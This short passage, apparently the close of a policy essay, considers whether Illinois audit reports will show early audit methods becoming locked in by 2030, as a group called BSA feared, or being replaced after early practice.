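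The Illinois audit reports should eventually show whether early methods become fixed, but that will take longer. If the 2030 audits still use 2028 methods when better ones are available, BSA will have been right to worry about lock-in. If auditors have replaced the weak methods by then, the early start will have given them the practice and access to do it.
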